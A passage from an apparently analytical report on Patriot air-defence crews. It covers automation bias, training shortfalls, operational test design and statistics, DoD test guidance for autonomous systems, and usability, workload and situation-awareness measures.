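| Double-hatting (managing system settings and fire control at once) | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Automation bias scored surprisingly low, given how large a part it plays in Hawley's explanation of the 2003 shootdowns. Many soldiers said Army training had stressed its consequences so heavily that they would not simply go along with the system when deciding whether to fire. The changes after 2003 may have worked, but the soldiers may also be overconfident, since people who trust software too much are unlikely to notice that they do.

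Experience seems to have made soldiers less confident. Air-defence warrant officers, the branch's technical specialists, worried more about automation bias than the others. The researchers suspected that soldiers who knew the system better could see more ways to rely on it wrongly, but the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison.

The eight problems also overlap. An operator who does not understand how a maintenance fault affects the radar has no reason to question the resulting track, so will probably accept the software's label. Soldiers who ranked poor understanding first may therefore have identified a cause of automation bias.

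Because the scores are rankings, they show only which problems the soldiers considered worse than others. A soldier had to give one problem a score of 1 even if all eight seemed dangerous. Opinions varied widely, and at least one soldier ranked automation bias as the worst problem. The study measured opinions rather than errors, so the Army could not use it to conclude that crews now check the software well enough.

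Soldiers told the researchers that they had taught themselves much of what they knew about Patriot, often on deployments, when they had time and access to the equipment. A soldier might know which settings to change after a particular message without knowing how the change affected the system. The researchers recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does and cross-training them in one another's jobs before they deploy.

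### Why drills fail

Drills work well for teaching a crew to set up a radar, because the crew follows the same steps in the same order each time. But in an air battle, the right next step depends on what the crew has just found out. Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could pass a test on every separate task and still be "clueless" about how to fight the battle as a whole.

Klein and Pierce, whom Hawley and colleagues cite, call the false confidence that drills produce "experiosclerosis". A crew that has it may handle 50 ordinary tracks quickly and correctly, then handle the one strange track as if it were ordinary.

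In 2004 the Defense Science Board recommended training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", meaning events that nobody has told them to expect. Crews then get practice in noticing that a situation is unusual, which no checklist can do for them. They can also make mistakes in a simulator and find out why.

For example, a trainer could run three exercises that begin with the same symbol for an anti-radiation missile. The symbol marks a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder in the first exercise, a false track caused by interference in the second, and a real missile in the third. A crew that learns "hold fire when you see this symbol" will pass the first two and lose its radar in the third. To pass all three, the crew has to look for evidence that distinguishes the three cases.

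Hawley and colleagues estimate that a surprise scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and play to win. If the Army only copies the 2003 shootdowns into its exercises, crews may learn to recognise those two cases but miss a different kind. Trainers therefore need a steady supply of new scenarios and people with enough expertise to write them.

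Too many surprises could also teach crews to distrust the software. If half the missile labels in training are false but only one in 20 is false in war, a crew may hesitate over many real missiles. Some exercises should therefore contain no surprises, and the crew should not know in advance which ones.

In training, feedback matters as much as the scenario. Hawley and colleagues want an expert to explain after each exercise why a decision was right or wrong. They call this deliberate practice and contrast it with the free play they often saw in Patriot units, where crews ran through scenarios without close supervision.

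Hawley's team and the air-defence school later tried out such a course on soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Armed Forces Journal reports that the training worked well and that the soldiers responded positively, but gives no figures. Units can now get the extra training equipment, but when the article appeared in 2011, there had been little progress on the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered more important.

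### How long it takes

The Army's short courses leave little room for this kind of practice. Hawley and colleagues compared three jobs, using figures from around 2005:

| Job | Time from novice to qualification |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months, including unit experience |
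| US air traffic controller for aircraft en route | 28 to 40 months |

The American assistant's initial course lasted 19 weeks, and more than half of it covered maintenance. At 40 hours a week, that left at most 380 hours for learning to fight an air battle. Four months of training in a unit might add about 680 hours if the soldier did nothing else. The total of 1,060 hours is about a fifth of the 5,000 that one psychologist, cited by Hawley and colleagues, gives as the minimum for turning a novice into an entry-level expert.

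The gap between Israeli and American training is wide enough to make it doubtful that American crews could learn both the routines and the exceptions in the time they had. However, longer training does not prove that Israeli crews make fewer mistakes, and expertise does not begin suddenly at 5,000 hours. In 2017, Hawley wrote that the Army had still not lengthened training substantially. It also moved soldiers to other jobs before they had become truly proficient.

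A new Army specialty planned for 2026 may affect the time available for training. Terrill (2026) reports in *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* that the specialty, 14W, was due to start on 1 October and would cover Patriot and THAAD, a system that intercepts longer-range ballistic missiles. An Army spokesman said it would merge 14E, the specialty of Patriot's tactical control assistants, with 14T, which covers the launchers.

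It is hard to tell whether this will give operators more practice. The Army calls the new soldiers "repairers" and wanted only about 300 at first. If they take over maintenance from the people at the consoles, operators could spend more of their course on the air battle. But if the same soldiers have to operate and repair two complicated systems, they may get less practice on each. The Army has a reason to look at this again. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* describes its air defenders as facing the largest air and missile defence fight in American history.

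### Can training make people reliable monitors?

By 2017, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise a highly automated weapon. They have to stay alert for hours while nothing happens, keep an accurate picture of the airspace and then intervene correctly within seconds. Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect anyone to do this reliably. Simulators do not remove the difficulty, because the extreme situations in which people most need to step in are the hardest to simulate.

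Drzymala and colleagues are more hopeful. They divide supervisory control into skills that the Army can teach, such as interpreting information and working as a crew, and recommend standard ways to measure each one. Evaluators often look only at outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile. A crew can get the right outcome by luck, so better measures would help trainers find weaknesses earlier. But the researchers concede that the Army cannot easily teach vigilance before a deployment, because crews seldom work long shifts until they are in the field, where shifts typically last 12 to 24 hours.

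Another reply is that people can manage imperfect software if someone warns them about its faults. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder that support this, as long as users know what kind of errors to expect and why they occur. The same researchers found that automation was worse than none when its reliability fell below about 75%. Their work makes a strong case for telling Patriot crews about known classification errors, which the Army failed to do before 2003. It helps less with faults that nobody has discovered yet.

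Air traffic control and aircraft carriers are sometimes cited as proof that organisations can work safely for years in complex, unpredictable conditions. Their staff treat near-misses as warnings and let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank. Hawley admires these organisations but does not think Patriot units are among them. Air traffic controllers also get experience that no training course can give a missile crew, because they handle real aircraft all day, while a Patriot crew may wait months for its first real engagement.

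The best answer to Hawley's doubt is probably to rely less on the crew's vigilance. Commanders could, for instance, shorten shifts or use warnings from other sensors to call a rested crew to the consoles. They could also keep the battery in semi-automatic mode unless they expect a missile attack, so that a moment's inattention would not let the software fire at a friendly aircraft. However, in that mode the same inattention could let the first missile of a surprise attack through.

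## Planning and running the operational test

In an operational test, a trained crew of ordinary soldiers or sailors uses the revised software and written procedures under conditions meant to resemble war, while evaluators record what they do. This is the best peacetime chance to find out whether a crew catches the software's mistakes, but only if the scenarios expose the crew to enough of them.

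### From developmental test to follow-on test

In a developmental test, engineers check a system against its specification. The armed service may then hold a limited user test, a smaller operational test, to find problems before the main one. The main test, called the initial operational test, comes before full-rate production. Follow-on tests check later changes and faults that the service says it has fixed.

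According to Defense Acquisition University's *Operational Testing*, a compilation of Pentagon rules, DOT&E must approve the test plan in writing for every programme it oversees. Typical users must operate the equipment, and the manufacturer's employees may do only the jobs they would do in combat. The service cannot base an initial operational test on computer models alone. After the test, DOT&E reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. The programme may not move past low-rate production until the secretary and Congress have that report.

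Testers can try out procedures in a separate trial before the main test, when a bad procedure is still easy to correct. *Test and Evaluation Plan (TEP) for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3* (Ash, Coard and colleagues, 1996) describes one that the Army completed two months before a follow-on test of Patriot. It had much the same structure as the main test but was shorter, and it concentrated on doctrine, procedures and training.

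Patriot has not gone through these steps in a simple order. After an initial operational test in 2002, the Army held three limited user tests. It then held another initial operational test with PDB-8, partly to inform a production decision on a new interceptor.

### What simulators, long exercises and live firings show

The 1996 plan included three kinds of trial. For the hardware-in-the-loop runs, three batteries would each send three crews to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The crews would use a real cabin and radar against simulated attacks, and each would face the same scenario at least twice. The whole battalion would also complete three 72-hour exercises, tracking live aircraft without firing. Finally, one battery would fire at two real targets, a surrogate ballistic missile and a drone, that arrived almost together.

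| Kind of trial | What it can show about the crew | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop run | Whether operators can pick out friendly aircraft during a heavy attack, and whether different crews react alike | The simulator may leave out evidence that the crew would have in war |
| Sustained operations | How fatigue, equipment faults and changes of shift affect decisions | Safety rules limit what the aircraft can do |
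| Live firing | Whether the crew and equipment can complete an engagement | The crew usually expects a target and has little to tell it apart from |

A live firing is the most convincing test to watch, but it probably shows the least about the crew's judgement, because a crew that fires at everything will pass if every object over the range is a target.

Long exercises are closer to a crew's ordinary work, but in 1996 the live aircraft could not fly at night for safety reasons, so the operators would have had none to identify when they were probably most tired. Aviation rules restricted jamming of the battery, and cost and safety ruled out real missile attacks during the exercises. Ash and colleagues wrote "None" under "Evaluation Limitations", although they acknowledged these limits on the test.

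### The old build as a baseline

Evaluators need a baseline for judging a new build. In 1996 they chose the previous version of Patriot, and the new version had to improve on it without losing anything the old one could do. This requirement guards against a change that improves performance against one threat but worsens it against another, as later happened with PDB-6.5.

The comparison between the old and new builds is weaker if the test includes only the new one. All three batteries in the 1996 plan had the new build, so the figures for the old one apparently had to come from earlier tests with other crews. A better design would have the same crews use both builds in the simulator, with half starting on the old build so that practice did not favour either one. This would take about twice as much simulator time.

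A baseline comparison can also miss faults that both builds share. If both label one friendly aircraft in 100 as a missile, the new build passes because it is no worse than the old one. The test therefore also needs a fixed limit on wrong engagements. The Army had such a limit for Patriot, a classified percentage, but Ash and colleagues put off testing it until the initial operational test of a later build, which took place in 2002, the year before the war.

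### Scenarios that a crew can get wrong

The 1996 plan called for 216 appearances by live aircraft, 188 hostile and 28 friendly, with jamming during 140 of the appearances. A crew that called every aircraft hostile would have been right 87% of the time. In the 2003 war, friendly flights were far more common, and American Patriot crews engaged no enemy aircraft.

A test with live aircraft cannot match the real ratio of friendly to hostile aircraft, because thousands of friendly flights would be too expensive. A simulator can come much closer. It can also add ambiguous tracks, such as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder or a false track that appears on two batteries' screens at once. Evaluators know what each track really is, so they can count the crew's mistakes exactly.

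The test should vary the settings as much as the targets. Ash and colleagues planned to vary the weapons control status between hold, tight and free, and to have the crew identify tracks both manually and automatically. They also listed semi-automatic and automatic firing modes, but they seem to have paired semi-automatic with aircraft and automatic with ballistic missiles. If so, the test could not have shown how the firing mode affected the crew, because the threat would have changed at the same time. It also would not have shown what happened when the software misclassified an aircraft as a missile, unless the scenario included an aircraft that was misclassified this way.

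Good records can settle questions that investigators struggled with after the 2003 shootdowns. In 1996, a recorder in each Patriot cabin would log messages and every switch pressed, five cameras would film the operators, and the range would track the true position of each aircraft. Evaluators could then tell whether a person ordered a shot or the software fired because nobody had stopped it.

### Surprises

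An operator who knows that a target is coming does not have to stay vigilant. During a live firing of PDB-7 in August 2012, the crews were not supposed to know when the targets launched, but a mistake by the test staff let them overhear the range's radio network. DOT&E's *Patriot*, a review of that year's tests, states that the effect of this is unknown and recommends unannounced launches within longer time windows.

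A longer test window costs more money because the range, aircraft and safety staff must be kept available. But waiting is a large part of what the test should measure, because in a realistic trial Major General Vane's minute of panic would not start on schedule.

The same problem affected a trial of how operators respond to cyber attack. According to DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS*, the crew in the PDB-6.5 test knew beforehand that testers would try to break into the system, which biased the results. DOT&E wanted future attacks to happen during the ordinary operational test, so operators would not know when to expect them.

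### Preparing the test crew

A test crew should know the system before the test, but not the scenario. Armies tend to plan this preparation as a list of courses. The soldiers for the Patriot follow-on test had their main training from June to the start of August 1995, with a two-week update the following January. Completing these courses did not guarantee that the soldiers could still fight an air battle when the main trials began in May 1996, nearly ten months after the main training.

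Hawley argues that testers must verify crews' competence directly. If a crew fires at 3 of 20 friendly aircraft and nobody measured its skill beforehand, evaluators cannot tell whether misleading software or poor crew skill caused the errors, even with statistical analysis afterwards. In a 1990 review of operational tests, Hawley and a colleague found that poor preparation of test crews was one of the most common reasons tests left evaluators' questions unanswered.

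The Army can also prepare a crew too well. If it gives its test crews six extra months of coaching that other units will never get, the results will not show how ordinary crews would perform. It should therefore prepare test crews to a standard that it intends to require, and pay for, in every unit. Evaluators can then record each crew's score before the test and check whether the weaker crews make most of the mistakes.

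### Accrediting the simulator

Simulators go through three checks. Verification establishes that the simulation works as its designers intended, and validation establishes that it matches the real world closely enough. In accreditation, an official accepts it for a particular use. That limit matters because a simulator that presents a radar with realistic missiles may still be useless for testing identification if its simulated aircraft cannot answer an IFF challenge.

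The Army had used its Patriot simulator in tests since the early 1980s without formally accrediting it. Ash and colleagues planned to accredit it in 1996, partly with data from pilot runs. The pilot runs would end on 26 April and the trials that counted would start on 6 May, leaving ten days to fix any problems found in the pilot runs.

### The PDB-6 limited user test

The Army tested PDB-6 to find out whether its software fixes had dealt with the faults of 2003. It also tried out the Fire Coordination Center. DOT&E's *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, its review for the 2006 fiscal year, and its review under the same title for 2007 give the order of events:

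| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August–September 2006 | Hardware-in-the-loop runs at Fort Bliss, Texas |
| September 2006 | Trials of data exchange with other air-defence systems, in Colorado |
| October–November 2006 | Three live firings |
| November 2006 | Sustained operations at McGregor Range |
| January–February 2007 | Further hardware-in-the-loop runs to retest the system |

In developmental testing, a Patriot battery had a critical failure every 7.8 hours on average, mainly because of the radar. The requirement was no more than one every 21 hours. Reliability was good in the later exercise, but frequent breakdowns before a test can take practice time away from the crew.

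The Army had only one simulator for the hardware-in-the-loop runs, so it could test only one battery at a time. DOT&E concluded that a robust evaluation of a whole battalion was impossible. The Fire Coordination Center was a battalion team, and much of its job would be sorting out conflicting reports from several batteries. A simulator that fed one battery could not recreate the false agreement between stations near Karbala.

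It also did not model jamming or IFF, so crews in those runs could not encounter a friendly aircraft that, like the Tornado, failed to reply to an IFF query.

Hawley's team served as the Army's human-factors evaluator and watched the test unit prepare from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance objectives. Hawley lists five faults:

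- The trainers concentrated on completing events and neglected what the soldiers could do afterwards.
- The unit spent too little effort on the air battle, its main task in the test.
- The performance standards were inadequate.
- The training methods did not suit the task.
- Crews got poor feedback after exercises.

The team had already warned the Army about many of these problems in its earlier study of Patriot training. During the test, planners often restricted or scripted events to get around the crews' weaknesses. Hawley calls the result a "hollow test", GAO's term for a test that takes place as required but adds little knowledge about the system.

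Friendly-fire engagements like those of 2003 happened again in the test. Hawley calls them "all-too-frequent", along with the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. He gives no count and does not say which part of the test they occurred in. DOT&E's two public reviews do not mention them.

This result is worrying but hard to interpret. The software may have misled the crews, the crews may have been too poorly trained to notice, or the network may have failed to give them information they needed. Because of the training faults, the public evidence isn't enough to separate these causes. Hawley also had a stake in the result, because his team had recommended better training and several of the changes under test. But other evaluators agreed with him about the training. DOT&E found that PDB-6 increased the workload of some operators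 and that some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. According to Hawley, the Army Evaluation Center reached the same conclusion about expertise.

All three live firings had meanwhile succeeded. Someone who saw only those would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the crews.

Hawley blames part of the trouble on the Army classifying soldiers' performance as a support matter rather than as part of the system's performance. The 1996 plan supports his claim. It listed separately the question of whether qualified soldiers could do their tasks, but the Army would consider that question answered if the equipment's human engineering and its health and safety had not become worse. Operators' proficiency was only supporting evidence, so a system could pass even if its crew performed badly.

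### Patriot tests after PDB-6

The test of PDB-6.5, from November 2009 to July 2010, was the first with two synchronised simulators, so the battalion could see a combined picture from two batteries. This was the minimum needed to recreate the situation near Karbala. But the simulators still did not model IFF, and the Army left out the sustained exercise. DOT&E had agreed to a smaller test because the software had changed less than expected.

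DOT&E found that PDB-6.5 did better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. It also concluded that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. This wording is stronger than in the PDB-6 review, which found that only some operations exceeded the training standard.

PDB-7 was tested from May 2012 to January 2013. Many of the test unit's experienced operators had moved to units about to deploy, so the crews included many beginners and varied widely in skill. DOT&E asked the Army to limit such transfers until the end of a test. It also asked for representative soldiers in all repeat tests, which suggests that the Army had not always used them.

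DOT&E's *Patriot*, its review for the following year, reported that the crews' engagement procedures had also lowered performance against some threats, so a crew that followed them perfectly could do worse than the equipment allowed. The Army had written the procedures for PDB-7 without first holding a robust trial of procedures. The review no longer listed the simulators' lack of IFF among its open recommendations, so the Army had probably corrected it by then, about seven years after DOT&E first raised it.

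The initial operational test of PDB-8 ended in November 2017. According to DOT&E's *PAC-3*, the new build was at least as good as PDB-7, but long-standing training shortfalls continued. There were also new problems in how people and equipment worked together, which DOT&E told the Army to fix. The details are in a classified DOT&E report.

| Build | Finding about the crew | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
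| PDB-6 | Some operations needed more expertise than the training standard | One battery at a time; poorly prepared crews |
| PDB-6.5 | The system was too complex for operators' abilities and training | No sustained exercise; crew expected the cyber attack |
| PDB-7 | Training was inadequate for complex engagements | Experienced operators had left; crews overheard launches |
| PDB-8 | Training shortfalls continued, with new problems between people and equipment | No details public |

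Four tests in eleven years found inadequate training, so the finding does not depend on one bad test unit. The public still does not know how often the crews fired at friendly aircraft in any of the four tests.

### IBCS and Aegis

Soldiers operated IBCS, the Army's newer command network, in its initial operational test at White Sands in 2022. Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman IBCS air and missile defence system complete key test phase* describes ten months of trials with many kinds of attack. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* reports that DOT&E completed a classified evaluation in March 2023, and that the follow-on test would check fixes for faults found in the initial test and earlier. The report does not state whether any of the faults concerned the crew's decisions.

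IBCS also took part in an annual series of Army trials that began in November 2023. The first trial lasted seven days, three with simulators and four with live aircraft, and was meant to assess a new radar connected to the network. DOT&E's *Integrated Fires Test Campaign (IFTC)* judged the trial inadequate for deciding whether the radar was effective, because the simulations were immature and unaccredited. The operators came from the battalion that the Army had earlier designated to test IBCS. Their experience helps make the test meaningful, but they may understand the system better than a unit that has just received it.

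Simulation problems also delayed the follow-on test of IBCS itself. The test began in June 2025, but the programme could not fully fix the tools meant to supply a realistic threat, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Army therefore had to repeat some simulator runs and expected to finish early in 2026.

On 2 October 2025, soldiers used IBCS to help defeat two cruise missiles in a flight test. Defense Daily's *Army Uses IBCS To Help Defeat Cruise Missile Threats* reported that the Army called this the culmination of the follow-on test. But DOT&E could not judge effectiveness until the simulator runs were complete, and it planned to classify its report. The two intercepts are good evidence that the network can direct a shot, but not that its operators would hold fire on a friendly aircraft mislabelled as a cruise missile.

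In March 2025, three months after the Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, the Navy tested Aegis on USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class, but problems with the ship cut the test short. DOT&E reports that tracking exercises revealed faults both in Aegis and in the network that ships use to share tracks. Testing also continued to raise concerns about the stability of Aegis software and the reliability of its displays. DOT&E did not yet have enough data to judge whether the series of Aegis software being tested was effective, and the Navy expected to continue testing into 2027.

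### How many trials are enough

Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft. If each engagement carried the same independent risk of doing so, the 95% confidence interval for that risk runs from roughly 2% to 52%. At a risk of about 2%, two or more such errors would occur in only 2.5% of sets of 11 engagements, and at 52%, two or fewer would be equally rare.

An interval this wide makes it hard to recognise an improvement. If the true rate stayed at 18%, as in 2003, a battery would have an 11% chance of completing its next 11 engagements without hitting a friendly aircraft.

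Testers therefore need many more trials. If a crew makes no wrong engagements in *n* independent trials, they can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* when:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a rate below 5%, *n* is 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. For a rate below 1%, it is 299. A single wrong engagement raises both numbers:

| Wrong engagements in the test | Trials to support a rate below 5% | Trials to support a rate below 1% |
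|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |

A trial here means one friendly aircraft that the crew could wrongly engage. Hostile targets do not count. The 28 friendly appearances in the 1996 plan could have ruled out only wrong-engagement rates above about 10%, even if no crew had engaged a friendly aircraft. If 500 friendly flights pass a battery in a campaign, a 10% rate would mean 50 wrong engagements.

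A test with 50 wrong recommendations can usually distinguish a good crew from a poor one. If crews pass by missing no more than five, a crew that catches 95% of errors will pass about 96% of the time, and one that catches 80% will pass about 5% of the time. But if only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a crew has to work through about 1,000 recommendations to see 50 wrong ones. Testers can shorten the test by making errors more frequent, but this may make the crew unusually suspicious.

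All these numbers are valid only if trials are independent, and repeated runs with one crew are not. The same two people bring the same misunderstandings to every run. If they think a missing IFF reply proves an aircraft hostile, they will probably make that mistake each time it comes up. They also learn, get tired and start to recognise the scenario. Testers can therefore learn a lot about one crew from sixty runs, but very little about how other crews would perform.

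Statisticians use a rough correction:

effective trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (trials per crew − 1) × correlation]

The correlation measures how similar a crew's results are to each other. At 0, they are no more alike than results from different crews, and at 1, any one result is enough to predict the rest. Suppose six crews do ten runs each and the correlation is 0.3, an invented figure.

60 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 16

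Sixty runs without a wrong engagement then provide as much evidence as about 16 independent runs, which supports only the claim that the rate of wrong engagements is below about 17%. Using sixty crews for one run each would give sixty independent runs, but that many crews would be very hard to find and train.

Adding crews does not help if they all see the same scenario, because the software may give the same aircraft the same label each time. All 59 crews could pass a test that never triggers the software's worst error. DOT&E favours design of experiments, in which testers vary several conditions in planned combinations to learn as much as possible from few runs. For an air-defence crew, those conditions could include the firing mode, jamming, the state of IFF and how long the shift has lasted. This makes better use of 60 runs, but they still cannot support a conclusion that requires 299.

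Testers accept so few trials because of the cost, which Ash and colleagues estimated at about $7.5 million for the 1996 test. Simulator runs are the only realistic way to reach hundreds of trials, so the statistics depend on the simulator's accreditation. Running more trials will not average out an error that affects every simulated aircraft.

### Guidance for autonomous and AI-enabled systems

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out responsibilities and procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It draws part of its authority from Directive 3000.09, which already required realistic tests of autonomous weapons, though mainly as a principle.

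The manual covers autonomous systems as well as AI-enabled ones, so it should apply to Patriot's automatic mode even if the software follows fixed rules and was not trained on data. A manual for AI alone might have excluded the type of software involved in the 2003 shootdowns.

The manual also implements a new general instruction on operational testing, DoD Instruction 5000.98. Defense Acquisition University's *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024) explains that the new policy overrides any conflicting operational-test rules in the older Instruction 5000.89. Federal law requires testing with typical users and DOT&E's approval of test plans, so a new instruction cannot remove either requirement.

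Two Department of Defense guidebooks cover the earlier, developmental stage. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) was published in February, and a guidebook on autonomous systems that covers Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September. Developmental testers can run software against thousands of simulated tracks and find many classification errors before any crew sees them. They can then pass the worst cases to the operational testers, who need realistic mistakes for their scenarios.

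The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, also plans to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, so that new weapons reach the forces sooner. Testing with soldiers earlier could reveal a confusing display while it is still cheap to change. But the Pentagon's own rules, as Defense Acquisition University reproduces them, warn that combining tests with training or exercises increases the risk of missing a significant problem. A contractor's engineers know the software too well to stand in for a crew, and a training exercise may include no wrong recommendations from the software.

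Faster testing also needs enough people to oversee it. In 2025, after a restructuring, DOT&E lacked the staff to approve the final plan for a test of battlefield medical software or to observe the test. If the same happened with an air-defence build, the Army alone might check whether the test scenarios included any friendly aircraft.

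## Measuring usability, workload and situation awareness

After a test, evaluators can count the friendly aircraft that a crew engaged, but the count does not show why the crew engaged them. The operators may have found the display confusing, had too much to do, or misunderstood what was happening in the air. Evaluators therefore measure usability, workload and situation awareness, and compare the results with what the crew did. The same measurements can show whether a crew meets a requirement such as being able to name the current mode.

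### Usability

The usual survey of usability is the System Usability Scale (SUS). Grier (2015), in *Surveys in Operational Test & Evaluation*, a briefing on Pentagon guidance, puts its share of usability studies at 43%. Operators fill it in immediately after finishing their tasks. They mark ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the statements alternate between praise and complaint:

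| Agreement raises the score | Agreement lowers the score |
|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it for the mission | 2. It is more complex than it needs to be |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4. I would need a technician's help |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 6. It is too inconsistent |
| 7. Others in my specialty would learn it quickly | 8. It is awkward to use |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 10. I had to learn a lot before I could start |

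To get the score, evaluators subtract 1 from each odd-numbered answer, subtract each even-numbered answer from 5, add up the ten results and multiply by 2.5. This is the same as:

SUS = 2.5 × (20 + sum of odd answers − sum of even answers)

On the System Usability Scale, which runs from 0 to 100, an operator who answers 4 to every odd item and 2 to every even item gives the system 2.5 × (20 + 20 − 10) = 75. This does not mean that the operator could use 75% of the functions. Percentile rankings exist for commercial products, but a missile console has little in common with them. For a new Patriot build, the most useful comparison is probably with the score the same operators gave the old build.

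The total score can hide serious difficulty in learning the system. Items 4 and 10 measure how easy the system is to learn, and the other eight measure how easy it is to use. If an operator strongly agrees with both learning complaints, those two items add nothing to the score, but it can still reach 75 with 30 of the 32 points available from the other eight. This matters for Patriot because DOT&E repeatedly found that its crews had too little training. Evaluators should therefore report the two learning items separately.

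There is good evidence that the SUS measures opinion consistently. Grier cites an analysis by Bangor, Kortum and Miller of 2,324 tests over ten years. The ten answers were highly consistent with one another (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the total correlated at 0.81 with a separate rating of user-friendliness. But that rating is also an opinion, and the SUS does not measure whether an operator identified any aircraft correctly. Under item 9, confidence raises the score whether or not the operator has reason for it, and a change in that answer from 2 to 5 adds 7.5 points.

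### Workload

Operators use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) to rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. For performance, 0 means perfect and 100 means failure, so that a high number is bad on every scale.

The operator then looks at the scales in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Six scales make 15 pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5, and the weights always add up to 15. Here is an invented set of answers from a tactical control officer after a simulated raid:

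| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Performance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 330 | 15 | 1,050 |

weighted workload = 1,050 ÷ 15 = 70

Many testers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which here gives 330 ÷ 6 = 55. The difference from the weighted score comes mostly from physical demand, which hardly matters at a console but counts for a sixth of the simple average. Either version is usable, but a comparison between two builds is meaningless if evaluators weight the ratings for only one of them.

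A NASA-TLX score of 70 does not by itself show whether the officer was overloaded. In Grier's list of workload surveys, a score of 4 out of 10 marks high workload on the older Cooper-Harper scales, but there are only question marks for the NASA-TLX. Its six separate ratings are more informative. A high rating for time pressure might lead the Army to change the override time, while a high rating for frustration might point to a clumsy display.

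When operators answer also matters. A crew that watches an empty sky for all but one minute of a 12-hour shift, and is under attack for that minute, might rate the whole shift as easy. Evaluators can avoid this by asking operators to rate only the attack as soon as it ends, although they still have to answer from memory.

A new build could lower workload scores by encouraging automation bias, because an operator who approves every recommendation without checking has less to do than one who looks for evidence. DOT&E's *Survey Design and Administration* shows a way to avoid misreading such scores. In its example, evaluators compare radar operators' workload ratings with the time the operators take to detect the first target, in both busy and quiet conditions. For Patriot, evaluators could compare the ratings with the share of wrong recommendations that crews accept. If crews accept 10% in quiet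 runs and 30% in busy ones, high workload may be part of the cause. If they accept 30% in both, reducing the workload probably won't help much.

### Situation awareness

The usual definition of situation awareness, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. A Patriot operator might notice a new missile symbol, understand that it lies on a friendly return route, and foresee that the software will fire as soon as a launcher is ready. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, the tactical director failed at the third level.

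Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, reviewed ways to measure this for the International Test and Evaluation Association's journal. The evidence in the table comes from their review:

| Method | What happens in the test | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the scenario (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, SAGAT) | The simulation stops at a random moment, the screens go blank and operators answer questions | Reliable, and predicts performance | It interrupts the battle |
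| Asking during play (Situation Present Assessment Method, SPAM) | Operators accept a waiting question when they have a quiet moment, and evaluators time the correct answers | Reliable, and predicts performance about as well as freezing | It adds a task, and a quiet moment may not come |
| Self-rating (for example, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, SART) | Operators rate their own awareness, usually after the mission | Predicts performance only weakly, and does not predict answers to factual questions | Operators may not know what they missed |
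| Observer rating (for example, the Situation Awareness Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale, SABARS) | An expert watches and scores the operators' behaviour | Some evidence that it predicts performance and agrees with factual questions | The observer has to guess what an operator is thinking |

Critics of SART also say that it mostly measures workload, because two of its three parts concern how much attention the task demands and how much the operator has available.

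In their review, Green and colleagues mainly recommend that testers stop relying on surveys when situation awareness is critical to a system. For equipment meant to improve awareness, which includes most command-and-control systems, they want objective measures and a comparison with the older system. They accept established self-ratings for equipment that might affect awareness but is not designed to improve it. By that standard, testers of Patriot or IBCS should ask crews factual questions.

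The evidence for factual questions is fairly strong but not entirely independent. It rests largely on meta-analyses, which combine many earlier studies, and Endsley, who invented the freezing method, wrote two of the main ones. But a separate team, Bakdash and colleagues, also found that freezing and asking during play predict performance about equally well. Some of the surveys that Green and colleagues discuss come from other fields, such as infantry combat, so their track record might not apply exactly to a missile crew.

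In one experiment in the review, Endsley found that an operator monitoring an automated system understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. The loss was at the second level of situation awareness, understanding. This is directly relevant to Patriot's two modes, because an operator in automatic mode might see every symbol and still not understand what the symbols mean. Questions about perception alone would miss that problem.

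Writing good questions takes a lot of preparation. Green and colleagues recommend a goal-directed task analysis, in which testers interview experts to work out an operator's goals, the decisions they involve and the information each decision requires. For a Patriot crew, the questions might include:

| Level | Question during the freeze | How evaluators check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which tracks have not answered the IFF challenge? | The software's log |
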